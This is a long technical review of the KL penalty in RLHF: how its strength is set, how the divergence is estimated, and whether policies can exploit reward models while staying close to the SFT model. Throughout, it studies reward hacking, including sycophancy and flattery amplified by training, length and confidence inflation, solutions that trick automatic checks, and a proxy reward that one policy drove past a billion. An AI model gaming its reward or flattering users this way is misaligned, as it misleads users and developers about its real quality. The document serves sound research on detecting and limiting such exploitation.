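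Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in all three repeats with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It led by 6.4 points with the largest model, where only one value of γ was tried, so that lead did not come from picking the best of several settings.

### Why the findings differ

The two studies' results most plausibly differ because of the training algorithm. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Because they made only one update per batch of responses, the method reduces to plain policy gradient with the group's average as a baseline, and it lacks PPO's implicit penalty on moving away from a recent policy. The KL penalty may therefore have restrained the policy in a way that PPO already did in Gao and colleagues'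 unpenalised runs.

Liu and colleagues also used GRPO but saw no benefit from the penalty. This may be because standard GRPO divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. If that standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.1 as the responses become more alike, the same difference in score counts for ten times as much, so a fixed penalty coefficient restrains the policy only a tenth as strongly. Ackermann and colleagues' variant leaves out this division.

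Model size is a weaker explanation. The benefit of the penalty grew with size in the AlpacaFarm runs, but the reward model for the largest model was also trained on half as many comparisons as the others. The penalty showed no benefit for Gao and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter policy, which is within the same range of sizes, or for Liu and colleagues' much larger one. The quality of the reward model may matter more, since a poor reward model has more errors for the penalty to guard against.

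Other comparisons confirm that the KL divergence doesn't determine the true reward by itself. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) found that policies trained with various KL coefficients began to over-optimise at divergences where policies trained with another method, which discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data, were still improving. Ackermann and colleagues also obtained higher gold scores at a given divergence by periodically updating the reference model. These results show that some methods can raise the gold score at a given divergence, but not that the ordinary KL penalty does.

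The penalty can also make the result worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way*, training without a penalty reduced the ratio of solutions that trick an automatic check to honest solutions, compared with the original model. Raising the penalty coefficient to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it pulled the policy back towards the original model's mix of the two.

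### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would start every run from the same SFT model and reward model, and vary only the KL coefficient, the learning rate and the algorithm. The algorithms would include PPO, plain policy gradient, and GRPO with and without the division by the standard deviation. The researchers would save policies often enough to catch an early peak in true reward, and measure each policy's true reward and KL divergence from the SFT model. They could then compare penalised and unpenalised policies at the same divergence, as well as the best policy from each run.

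Each method would need the same number of tuning runs. An unpenalised method could use some of its runs to tune the learning rate, which might have made it work for the smallest model in the AlpacaFarm comparison. The researchers would choose settings and stopping points on one set of prompts and report results on another. Reliably detecting a three-point difference in win rate takes roughly 4,000 test prompts. The whole experiment would also need several repeats with new SFT and reward models, given how much changing these models affected Ackermann and colleagues' results.

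The stopping rule also has to be practical for developers. Ackermann and colleagues stopped their runs according to a win rate, which is cheap to measure with a model as the judge but slow and expensive with human judges. It would be more realistic to stop at a KL limit chosen from an earlier run and have human raters check only the final policies.

If the penalised and unpenalised curves coincided for every algorithm, developers could drop the penalty and stop training at the limit. If the curves separated only for plain policy gradient and GRPO, smaller or better-controlled steps could replace the penalty. If the penalised curve stayed higher even with PPO and a well-tuned learning rate, that would be the first clear evidence that penalising distance from the SFT model during training produces a better policy than checking the distance afterwards.

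## How is the strength of the penalty chosen?

A developer can fix the KL coefficient β, or let β adjust to hold some other quantity fixed. A constant β sets how much reward the policy must gain for each nat of divergence, but it doesn't set how far the policy will diverge. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. This made the runs hard to compare, since one might score higher only because its policy had moved farther.

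### A coefficient that follows a target

For some experiments, they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. At each update, their controller computes the relative error e and then changes β:

$$e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{target}}{\mathrm{target}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e)$$

The clip function limits the error to between −0.2 and 0.2. If the target is 6 nats and the KL divergence is 6.6 nats, the error is 0.1 and β grows by 1% per update. At 12 nats, the error is 1, which the clip reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2% per update. Doubling β at that rate takes about 35 updates. At 3 nats, β shrinks by 2% per update.

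The controller changes β whenever the divergence differs from the target, so it corrects for the scale of the scores. If every score doubled, β would eventually double too, whereas a constant β would leave the penalty weaker relative to the scores. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward model's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the reference model's responses, which kept the scale consistent when they retrained the reward model during a run.

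Other projects have changed how quickly the controller responds. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) generally used 0.2 instead of 0.1, which halves the time needed to double β. *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, uses a PID controller, a standard engineering device, which adjusts β according to the current error, the accumulated past errors and how fast the error is changing. Tracking the rate of change lets it start raising β when the divergence is still below the target but climbing quickly.

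### What each method holds fixed

PPO originally had its own adaptive KL rule, for a different purpose. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, measured the divergence between the policies before and after each update. They doubled β for the next update if the divergence was more than 1.5 times the target, and halved it if the divergence was less than the target divided by 1.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the best adaptive setting scored 0.74 and the best constant β scored 0.72. Clipping the updates scored 0.82 and became the usual form of PPO. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the doubling and halving rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

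PPO's rule, like clipping, limits each step but not the total distance from the SFT model. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so 30 updates of 0.01 nats each in the same direction add up to about 30² × 0.01 = 9 nats.

A hard KL budget sets a maximum instead of a price. An older algorithm, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), does this for each update. Schulman and colleagues explain that it uses a limit because a single β rarely works well across different problems, or even throughout one problem. For the distance from the SFT model, the simplest version is to stop training at the limit. Another is to maximise the reward subject to the condition that the divergence is at most K, which leads to the expression

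$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) - K\big)$$

Training raises β when the divergence is above K and lowers it, but not past zero, when the divergence is below K. A coefficient learned this way is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and Ziegler and colleagues' controller adjusts its coefficient in nearly the same way.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, put the constraint on the proxy reward. They call the score beyond which true quality declines the *proxy point*. In one version of their method, the policy has to reach that score while staying as close as possible to the original model. With one reward model and a proxy point of θ, the objective is

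$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \xi\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \theta\big)$$

The multiplier ξ rises while the average score is below θ and falls while it is above. Dividing everything by ξ gives the ordinary penalised reward with β = 1/ξ. But ξ can become negative after the score overshoots θ, and training then pushes the score back down.

They tested the idea with GPT-2 continuing everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a human reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. When they trained on either reward alone with no KL penalty, an average of other text-quality metrics rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best pair of scores differed from the two separate peaks, so they fitted a surface to results from several runs to find it. They also found a way to search for it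 within a single run. Both approaches need some measure of true quality, and automatic metrics are a weak substitute for human ratings.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* adapted the method to a single learned reward model and located the proxy point with a gold model. In *L3Ms*, Dhillon, Shi and colleagues (2025) use constraints more broadly, training a model on a task while requiring it to meet conditions specific to the application.

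| Method | Held fixed | Free to change |
|---|---|---|
| Constant β | Reward required per nat | Final divergence and score |
| KL controller | Divergence from the reference model | β and score |
| PPO's adaptive rule | Divergence from the previous policy at each update | β and total divergence |
| Hard KL budget | Maximum divergence | β, or the length of the run |
| Proxy-point constraint | Proxy reward | Weight on the reward, and divergence |

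For a single prompt and a perfect optimiser, a constant β, a KL target and a reward target all select from the same family of policies. In the earlier example with three possible responses, β = 1, a KL target of 0.12 nats and a proxy reward target of 0.29 all give the same best policy. The choice between them matters when conditions change. If the scores are rescaled, a KL target still selects the same policy, but a reward target has to be rescaled too. However, useless drift, such as opening every answer with "Sure", counts towards a KL target but not a reward target.

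A KL target also applies only to the average over prompts. A policy that averages 6 nats may be 1 nat from the SFT model on half of the prompts and 11 nats from it on the others. For DPO, *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets a separate penalty coefficient, β, for each training example. Without extra training, it estimates what the policy would look like under a slightly different β. The log probabilities of the best policy under the penalty depend linearly on 1/β, so averaging the policy's log probabilities with the reference model's approximates the best policy for twice the β.

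### Instability with an adaptive coefficient

The controller reacts slowly, which can leave the penalty too weak early in training. The policy starts with a divergence of zero, so β shrinks by 2% at every update until the divergence reaches the target. If that takes 100 updates, β falls to 13% of its initial value. The policy then passes the target with little penalty, and β needs about 100 more updates at the maximum rate to recover.

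Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) saw behaviour that would fit this pattern in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*. They trained models to be helpful and harmless using PPO with Ziegler and colleagues' controller. The reward rose and then deteriorated for policies of 125 million and 1 billion parameters. They compared one run of the smaller model with a run that had no KL control. The uncontrolled policy reached a higher reward at a much larger divergence, while the controlled policy's reward began to drop partway through. They attribute the drop to the policy having moved so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward.

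This is fairly weak evidence against adaptive coefficients. The comparison used one random seed and did not include a constant β. The researchers also saw instability without the controller. They plotted the reward model's own score, which ought to fall when a penalty pulls back a policy that has gone too far. PPO was more stable with larger models. The researchers' own algorithm, which uses a constant coefficient, was generally steadier, but PPO controlled the divergence slightly better at 6 billion parameters.

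Adaptive coefficients have since become less common. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 post-training course, Lambert says that practice has returned to a small constant β, and that many recipes for training reasoning use no penalty. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used open-source training library, removed the adaptive controller. Another library, Open Instruct, uses a constant β of 0.05.

### Choosing the target

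A controller can hold the divergence at 6 nats, but it doesn't measure whether the reward model is still accurate there. The target is a guess about where the scores stop being reliable, and a bad guess can be worse than a constant β. In the three-response example, a constant β of 1 keeps the exploit at 1.3% of responses. That policy's divergence is below 6 nats, so a controller with that target would lower β to about 0.47, where the exploit makes up 71% of responses.

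Published targets vary widely, partly because responses differ in length. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, or 0.33 nats per token. Zhu and colleagues used a target of 6 for answers of up to 128 tokens, which is about 0.05 per token for the longest answers if the target is a total in nats. *Pixelis* sets a target of 0.15 per token, which comes to 30 nats for a 200-token response.

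The most direct way to choose a target divergence is to have people compare responses from policies at several divergences, as Stiennon and colleagues did, and set the target a little below the point where ratings start to fall. Moskovitz and colleagues describe repeated human evaluation during training as simple but expensive. A held-out reward model, which the policy is never trained against, is cheaper. If its scores fall while the proxy reward rises, the policy is probably exploiting the proxy. But a held-out model trained on the same comparisons may share the proxy's mistakes, in which case both scores will keep rising.

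Many projects try several values and compare the results, as the InstructGPT researchers did for a constant β. de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, trained a model to write in combinations of styles, such as informal and negative. They used an adaptive coefficient, tried initial values between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded any run that ended with a KL divergence above 20. In their experience, larger divergences coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward.

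A target chosen in any of these ways may not suit the next reward model. In the earlier illustration of Gao and colleagues' law for reinforcement learning, a modest improvement in the reward model moved the peak in true quality from 7.4 nats to 20. Keeping the old target would waste much of that improvement. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, even a low KL limit may not stop the policy from exploiting them.

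### Estimating the divergence from samples

Controllers and budgets both need to know the current divergence, which software has to estimate from sampled responses. Let w be the probability of a response under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. Three estimators are common, and Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, explains the reasoning behind the less obvious ones:

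$$k_1 = -\log w, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log w)^2, \qquad k_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

The first estimator is the log ratio, which averages to the KL divergence but can be negative for a single response. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that a noisy sample can therefore give a negative estimate of the KL divergence, which is never negative. The second estimator is never negative, but its average is slightly wrong. The third adds w − 1 to the log ratio. The average of w over the policy's responses is 1, so this doesn't change the estimator's average, and it makes every estimate zero or more.

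In the earlier example with two possible responses, the SFT model writes each one 50% of the time, while the policy writes one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The true divergence is 0.37 nats.

| Estimator | First response (90%) | Second response (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| k₂ | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| k₃ | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Here k₃ is about as noisy as k₁, but it is much less noisy when the policy is close to the reference model. If the policy writes the two responses 55% and 45% of the time, the true divergence is 0.005 nats. The standard deviation of k₁ is then 20 times the divergence, while that of k₃ is only 13% of it. But k₃ can become extremely noisy when the policy rarely writes something that the reference model often writes. According to PyTorch's documentation, k₃ is also unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the policy whose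 probabilities it uses.

### Penalising through the reward or through the loss

These estimators measure the divergence, but training needs its gradient, which is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\;\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]$$

The penalty can be included in the reward or in the loss. InstructGPT's method subtracts it from the reward as a plain number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes heavily penalised responses less likely. GRPO usually adds an estimate of the penalty to the loss and differentiates it directly. This treats the sampled responses as fixed, so the gradient doesn't account for how changing the policy changes which responses it writes.

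In either case, each response gets a number that multiplies its ∇log π. The table below shows these numbers for the same two responses, with the policy at 90% and 10%. Only the difference between the two columns matters, and training makes the response with the larger number less likely.

| Implementation | First response | Second response | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ in the reward | 0.59 | −1.61 | Towards the reference |
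| k₂ in the loss | 0.59 | −1.61 | Towards the reference |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.44 | −4.00 | Towards the reference |
| k₁ in the loss | 1 | 1 | None |
| k₃ in the reward | 0.14 | 2.39 | Away from the reference |

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that only the first two rows match the true gradient when responses are sampled from the current policy. With k₁ in the loss, the reference model drops out of the gradient, so the penalty contributes only noise. With k₃ in the reward, the penalty is largest for the response that the policy already produces too rarely, so training makes it even rarer.

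*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also shows that the k₃ loss, GRPO's usual choice, follows the gradient of the opposite KL divergence, from the reference model to the policy. Its multiplier is 1 − w, which cannot exceed 1 however much the policy has raised a response's probability. This weakens the protection against exploits. If we treat each response in the three-response example as a single token, the best policy under this penalty with β = 1 writes the exploit about 80% of the time, compared with 1.3% under the ordinary penalty. This happens because the opposite divergence averages over the reference model's responses, and only one in 10,000 of those is the exploit.

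*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared four of these implementations by training two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Putting k₃ in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, from 0.05 to 1. Putting k₁ in the loss made some runs unstable, though Liu, Liu and colleagues found that it made almost no difference in a smaller model. Both results are consistent with k₁ in the loss acting as noise with an average of zero.

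The other two implementations trained stably, and k₁ in the reward did better than k₃ in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training task for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. Some of this advantage may come from a difference in penalty strength, because the same β does not restrain the policy equally in the two implementations, and smaller values of β gave better results in both. The reward was computed by checking answers against the correct ones, so these experiments do not show which implementation better limits exploitation of a learned reward model.

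Standard GRPO divides scores by their standard deviation, which can weaken the penalty relative to the scores if the penalty is a separate term in the loss. A penalty inside the reward keeps its relative weight because it is divided along with the score.

Further bias appears when the responses come from an older version of the policy, which is common in large training runs because text generation and model updates run in parallel. Liu, Liu and colleagues note that PPO's correction for outdated responses also applies to a penalty in the reward, but software that puts the penalty in the loss usually omits the correction. Shah and colleagues found that all four of their implementations gave biased gradients in this setting. Even so, with β at only 0.005, k₁ in the reward and k₃ in the loss both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

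### Clipping the log ratio

A few responses with extreme log ratios can make the estimated penalty very noisy, so some developers clip each log ratio to lie between −τ and τ. Tang, Chen and He (2026) show in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that a smaller τ reduces the sampling noise but changes the objective, which introduces an error that more data does not remove.

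To balance the two, they derive a rule for the share of responses to clip. With n prompts, K responses to each and a permitted failure probability of δ, the share is

$$2\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right)$$

With four responses to each prompt and δ at 5%, the rule clips the most extreme 14% of log ratios when there are 1,000 prompts and 4.4% when there are 10,000. The rule minimises an upper bound on the error in estimating the penalised objective, so it may not give the best policy.

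Clipping also weakens the penalty on responses that have become much more likely than they were under the SFT model. In the three-response example with β = 1, a policy that always wrote the exploit would have a log ratio of 9.2 and a penalised reward of 5 − 9.2 = −4.2. Clipping the log ratio at τ = 4 would raise its penalised reward to 5 − 4 = 1, above the 0.17 that the best policy earns under the unclipped penalty.

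## Can a policy exploit the reward model while staying close?

However developers set the penalty, it acts on an average over all of the policy's responses. That average can stay small even if a few responses change extremely or many change mildly. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain response once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The policy is now 10,000 times as likely to write it, but if nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.082 nats. Raising the share of responses that flatter the user from 50% to 70% also adds 0.082 nats. Either change would fit easily within the targets of 6 or 8 nats used in some published experiments.

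Whether training makes such changes depends on the reward model's errors. A response that the policy writes once in a hundred times must score very high to raise the average reward much, but a feature that appears in half of all responses can do so by inflating their scores only slightly.

### Rare responses with enormous scores

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that no KL limit is small enough to prevent exploitation if extremely high scores are not rare enough. Let P(r > t) be the probability that a response from the reference model scores above t. The scores are *heavy-tailed* if this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows:

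$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,P(r > t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

Otherwise they are *light-tailed*, as in a normal or exponential distribution. With a heavy tail such as P(r > t) = t⁻², one response in 10,000 scores above 100. With an exponential tail, P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the probability of such a score is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

To exploit a heavy tail, pick a high threshold t and a number c. Let the policy score above t with probability c/t, and otherwise behave like the reference model. Those responses all score more than t, so they add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. The cost in KL divergence is approximately

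$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r > t)}$$

With the t⁻² tail, this equals (c/t) log(ct), which shrinks towards zero as t grows. For c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the policy raises the probability of a score above a million from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁵. The formula gives 10⁻⁵ × log 10⁷ = 0.00016 nats, and the exact figure is 0.00015, because all other responses become very slightly less likely. The average reward rises by at least 10. (For this tail it rises by about 20, since responses above t score 2t on average.)

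With the exponential tail, the cost stays near c nats however high the threshold is. The table gives exact costs for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Policy's share of responses above t | Cost with a t⁻² tail | Cost with an exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

Under the exponential tail, other policies can raise the average by 10 with less divergence, but every one needs at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that light and heavy tails differ this way in general. With light tails, a given KL divergence allows only a limited gain in average score, and that limit shrinks to zero as the divergence does. With heavy tails, for any gain and any divergence above zero, there is a policy that achieves that gain at that divergence. Raising β doesn't prevent this, because a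 higher threshold always achieves the same reward with fewer nats, and the earlier bound on the reward error becomes infinite.

If the true reward has light tails and only the reward model's errors have heavy ones, a policy's proxy reward can go to infinity as its KL divergence approaches zero, while its true reward ends up no higher than the reference model's. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart* because all of the apparent improvement is false. Most responses may be unharmed, and in the example above, 99,999 of every 100,000 are as good as before. A developer who monitored only the proxy reward and the KL divergence would mistake this for a great success.

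### When weakening the penalty is safe

The same paper has a more encouraging theorem, which treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the true reward and the error are independent and both have light tails, the true reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously, then the true reward of the best penalised policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. The formal statement omits independence, but the paper's discussion makes clear that the theorem needs it.

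Independence is a strong assumption, because it requires the reward model to make the same kinds of error on excellent responses as on mediocre ones. Kwa and colleagues show that it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In their example, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so selecting for ever higher scores can't push the average true reward above 1.

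They concede that the error and the true reward don't seem to be independent in real reward models. The open reward models they examined appeared to have light tails, so they also need to explain why the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' results. They prefer the explanation that whatever earns a response a large error also tends to make it worse. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors.

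A simulation shows that heavy tails alone could produce such a fall. It drew true rewards with a standard deviation of 2, added independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and selected the best of n samples, with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually peaked when n was about 100 to 1,000 (a KL divergence of 3.6 to 5.9 nats) and then declined. A rise and fall in true reward therefore doesn't show whether the errors are heavy-tailed or depend on quality.

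### The tails of real reward models

Strictly speaking, no real reward model has heavy tails, because only finitely many texts fit in its context window and one of them has the highest score. In practice, exploiting the reward model while staying close depends on whether scores rise fast enough, over the range they cover, to make up for how improbable the highest-scoring texts are.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. The Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed. So did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but a policy that starts from a chat model is unlikely to write random tokens.

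A sample of 16,000 says little about responses with a probability of one in a billion. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring strings, using a method designed to find text that defeats a chatbot's safety training. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that wrote this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

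$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

Its average reward would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019. (The paper gives 0.0257, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) That is a very small gain for 13.35 nats. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could restrict itself to the best-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary responses. The reward gained from the string would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.0014.

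This is reassuring for these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings, and a better method might find higher scores. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Rewards from other sources may behave differently, and the researchers mention trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails.

They also concede that training might not find the policies in their proof, which are only one family of high-scoring policies. They think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which could allow the true reward to rise. PPO couldn't jump to an exploit that it never samples, but it could get there gradually if each small step towards it raised the score.

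In one experiment, they created such a path by treating a reward model's score as the true reward and adding an artificial heavy-tailed error to form a proxy reward. The error depended on how often a response contained the word "the". They trained Pythia 1B on this proxy with PPO, adjusting the KL coefficient during training to target a KL divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the policy wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later its responses consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion.

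This is weak evidence for exploitation at a low KL divergence, because text full of "the" is so unlikely under the original model that the policy had probably far exceeded its KL target. If the controller worked like Ziegler and colleagues', β would have needed over 1,000 updates to grow a billionfold, so the penalty may have grown too slowly to restrain the policy.

Limiting the reward prevents this kind of exploit. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a method that replaces the score with the Bradley-Terry probability that a response beats a reference response. The reward then lies between 0 and 1, so a response that the policy writes once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.00001 to the average. But a limit can also hide differences that matter. For example, clipping could give a trading system the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

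### Length, flattery and confidence

A limit on the reward does little to curb habits the SFT model already has. Suppose half of its responses agree with a user's mistaken belief, and the reward model scores those responses only 0.1 higher than the others. With β at 0.1, the policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the odds of agreement by e. Agreement rises from 50% to 73%, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of only 0.11 nats.

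A policy can also change the length of its responses with little KL divergence from the SFT model. If the SFT model's response lengths are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the policy can raise the mean to 300 with a KL divergence of as little as 0.5 nats.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general formula for such changes. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and here it means agreeing with a false belief. If the SFT model agrees with probability p, the best penalised policy's probability of agreeing changes by

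$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the SFT model's agreeing responses and m₀ is the average over the rest. The factor p(1−p) is largest when p is 50%. In the example above, if the SFT model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same score advantage would have raised this to just 2.7%. The penalty therefore works well against behaviour that the SFT model rarely shows, and poorly where the SFT model is undecided.

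Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic as n grew, while on the others it made the model less sycophantic. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than its SFT model. The researchers report n instead of KL divergence, but best-of-n sampling stays close to the model it samples from, with a divergence of at most 3.2 nats for n = 64.

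Some of these biases come from ordinary training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote responses to make them longer, more list-like, more jargon-heavy, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. They compared the preferences of four reward models with the majority view of three people. The reward models disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, which is worse than chance. They disagreed about lists only around 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.

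In a sample of these reward models' training data, when only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models could therefore have learned these preferences from the kind of text they were supposed to score accurately, and keeping the policy close to that text wouldn't remove them.

Stated confidence shows the same pattern. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models gave the same answer a higher reward when its confidence score was high, even if the answer was bad. Models trained with PPO or DPO also stated higher confidence than their SFT versions did.

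### How much these habits grow in training

Published experiments rarely report both the size of a bias and the KL divergence in nats, so there is little evidence that such biases grow at small divergences. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a paper on training a company's in-house assistant, found that DPO increased the average answer on one benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. GRPO also exploited its reward model's bias towards long answers. The developers then raised the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 and added a length penalty, which together brought the average down to 1,220 tokens. They report that without the stronger KL penalty, quality stagnated while the reward kept rising. The stronger KL penalty therefore seems to have helped, though they did not rely on it alone to control length.

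A policy doesn't always acquire its reward model's biases, at least in a short run. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.02. After 600 steps, its average response had grown only from 192 to 204 tokens, and its average stated confidence was still about 80%. A cap of 256 tokens left little room for longer responses, but it doesn't explain the steady confidence.

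Behaviour can also improve while the divergence stays small. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO to reduce sycophancy, and its final version gained reward steadily while the KL divergence stayed nearly flat and close to zero. A low divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy's behaviour has barely changed.

### Why the penalty can't tell an exploit from an improvement

*GARDO* (2025) points out, for image generators, that if two samples are equally likely under the reference model, the proxy reward alone determines which one the best penalised policy produces more often. For the earlier post about a first date at the beach, suppose that 20% of the SFT model's summaries mention that this is the man's first date, and that 20% end with "What should I do?", independently of each other. Suppose too that either addition raises the score by 0.3, although the first supplies a missing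 fact and the second is padding. With β at 0.3, the best penalised policy includes each addition in 40% of its summaries, and each adds 0.11 nats to the KL divergence. Doubling β reduces both frequencies to 29%, so a stronger penalty reduces the improvement as much as the exploit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make the argument precise for training in which an automatic check accepts or rejects each answer. If K is the KL divergence from the reference model, the probability of an exploit can change by at most

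$$\sqrt{K/2}$$

At 0.082 nats the bound is 20 percentage points, the size of the increase in flattery at the start of this section. At 2 nats it is 100 percentage points, so it no longer rules anything out. The bound also limits only the size of a change, not its direction. If every wrong answer the check accepts were right, and every right answer it accepts were wrong, the rewards and the KL penalty would be the same, so training would produce the same policy. A penalty that depends only on the policy and the reference model therefore cannot guarantee fewer exploits without also risking fewer correct answers. Moya and colleagues show that a guarantee requires further information about correctness, such as people's checks of some accepted answers.

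For flattery, people's judgements may not supply that information. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models scored flattering responses higher about as often as people preferred them. A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would still reward flattery as much as they like it, and the extra flattery would register as progress in an experiment that used the same raters' preferences as the true reward. Using a language model as the judge could make this worse, because the three commercial models they tested chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

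Developers can penalise a known bias directly, but the policy may then exploit another. When Lamparth and colleagues added a strong length penalty to their GRPO runs, the average response shrank to 170 tokens. Average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. These runs used the same KL penalty coefficient as the runs where confidence and accuracy had held steady.

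## Would another measure of distance protect better?

KL divergence is lenient towards rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. If training makes a response 10,000 times as likely, its log ratio is only 9.2. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)}\right] - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y|x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

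Some authors put a factor of ½ in front, which halves every figure below.

Suppose training raises one response's probability from 0.0001 to 0.1 and scales down the others to compensate. That response contributes 0.1 × log 1,000 = 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, and the slightly lower probabilities of the other responses reduce the total to 0.60 nats. It contributes 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 to the chi-squared divergence. The table also includes the two earlier changes that have the same KL divergence.

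| Change in a response's or habit's probability | KL (nats) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | 0.082 | 0.16 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 100 |
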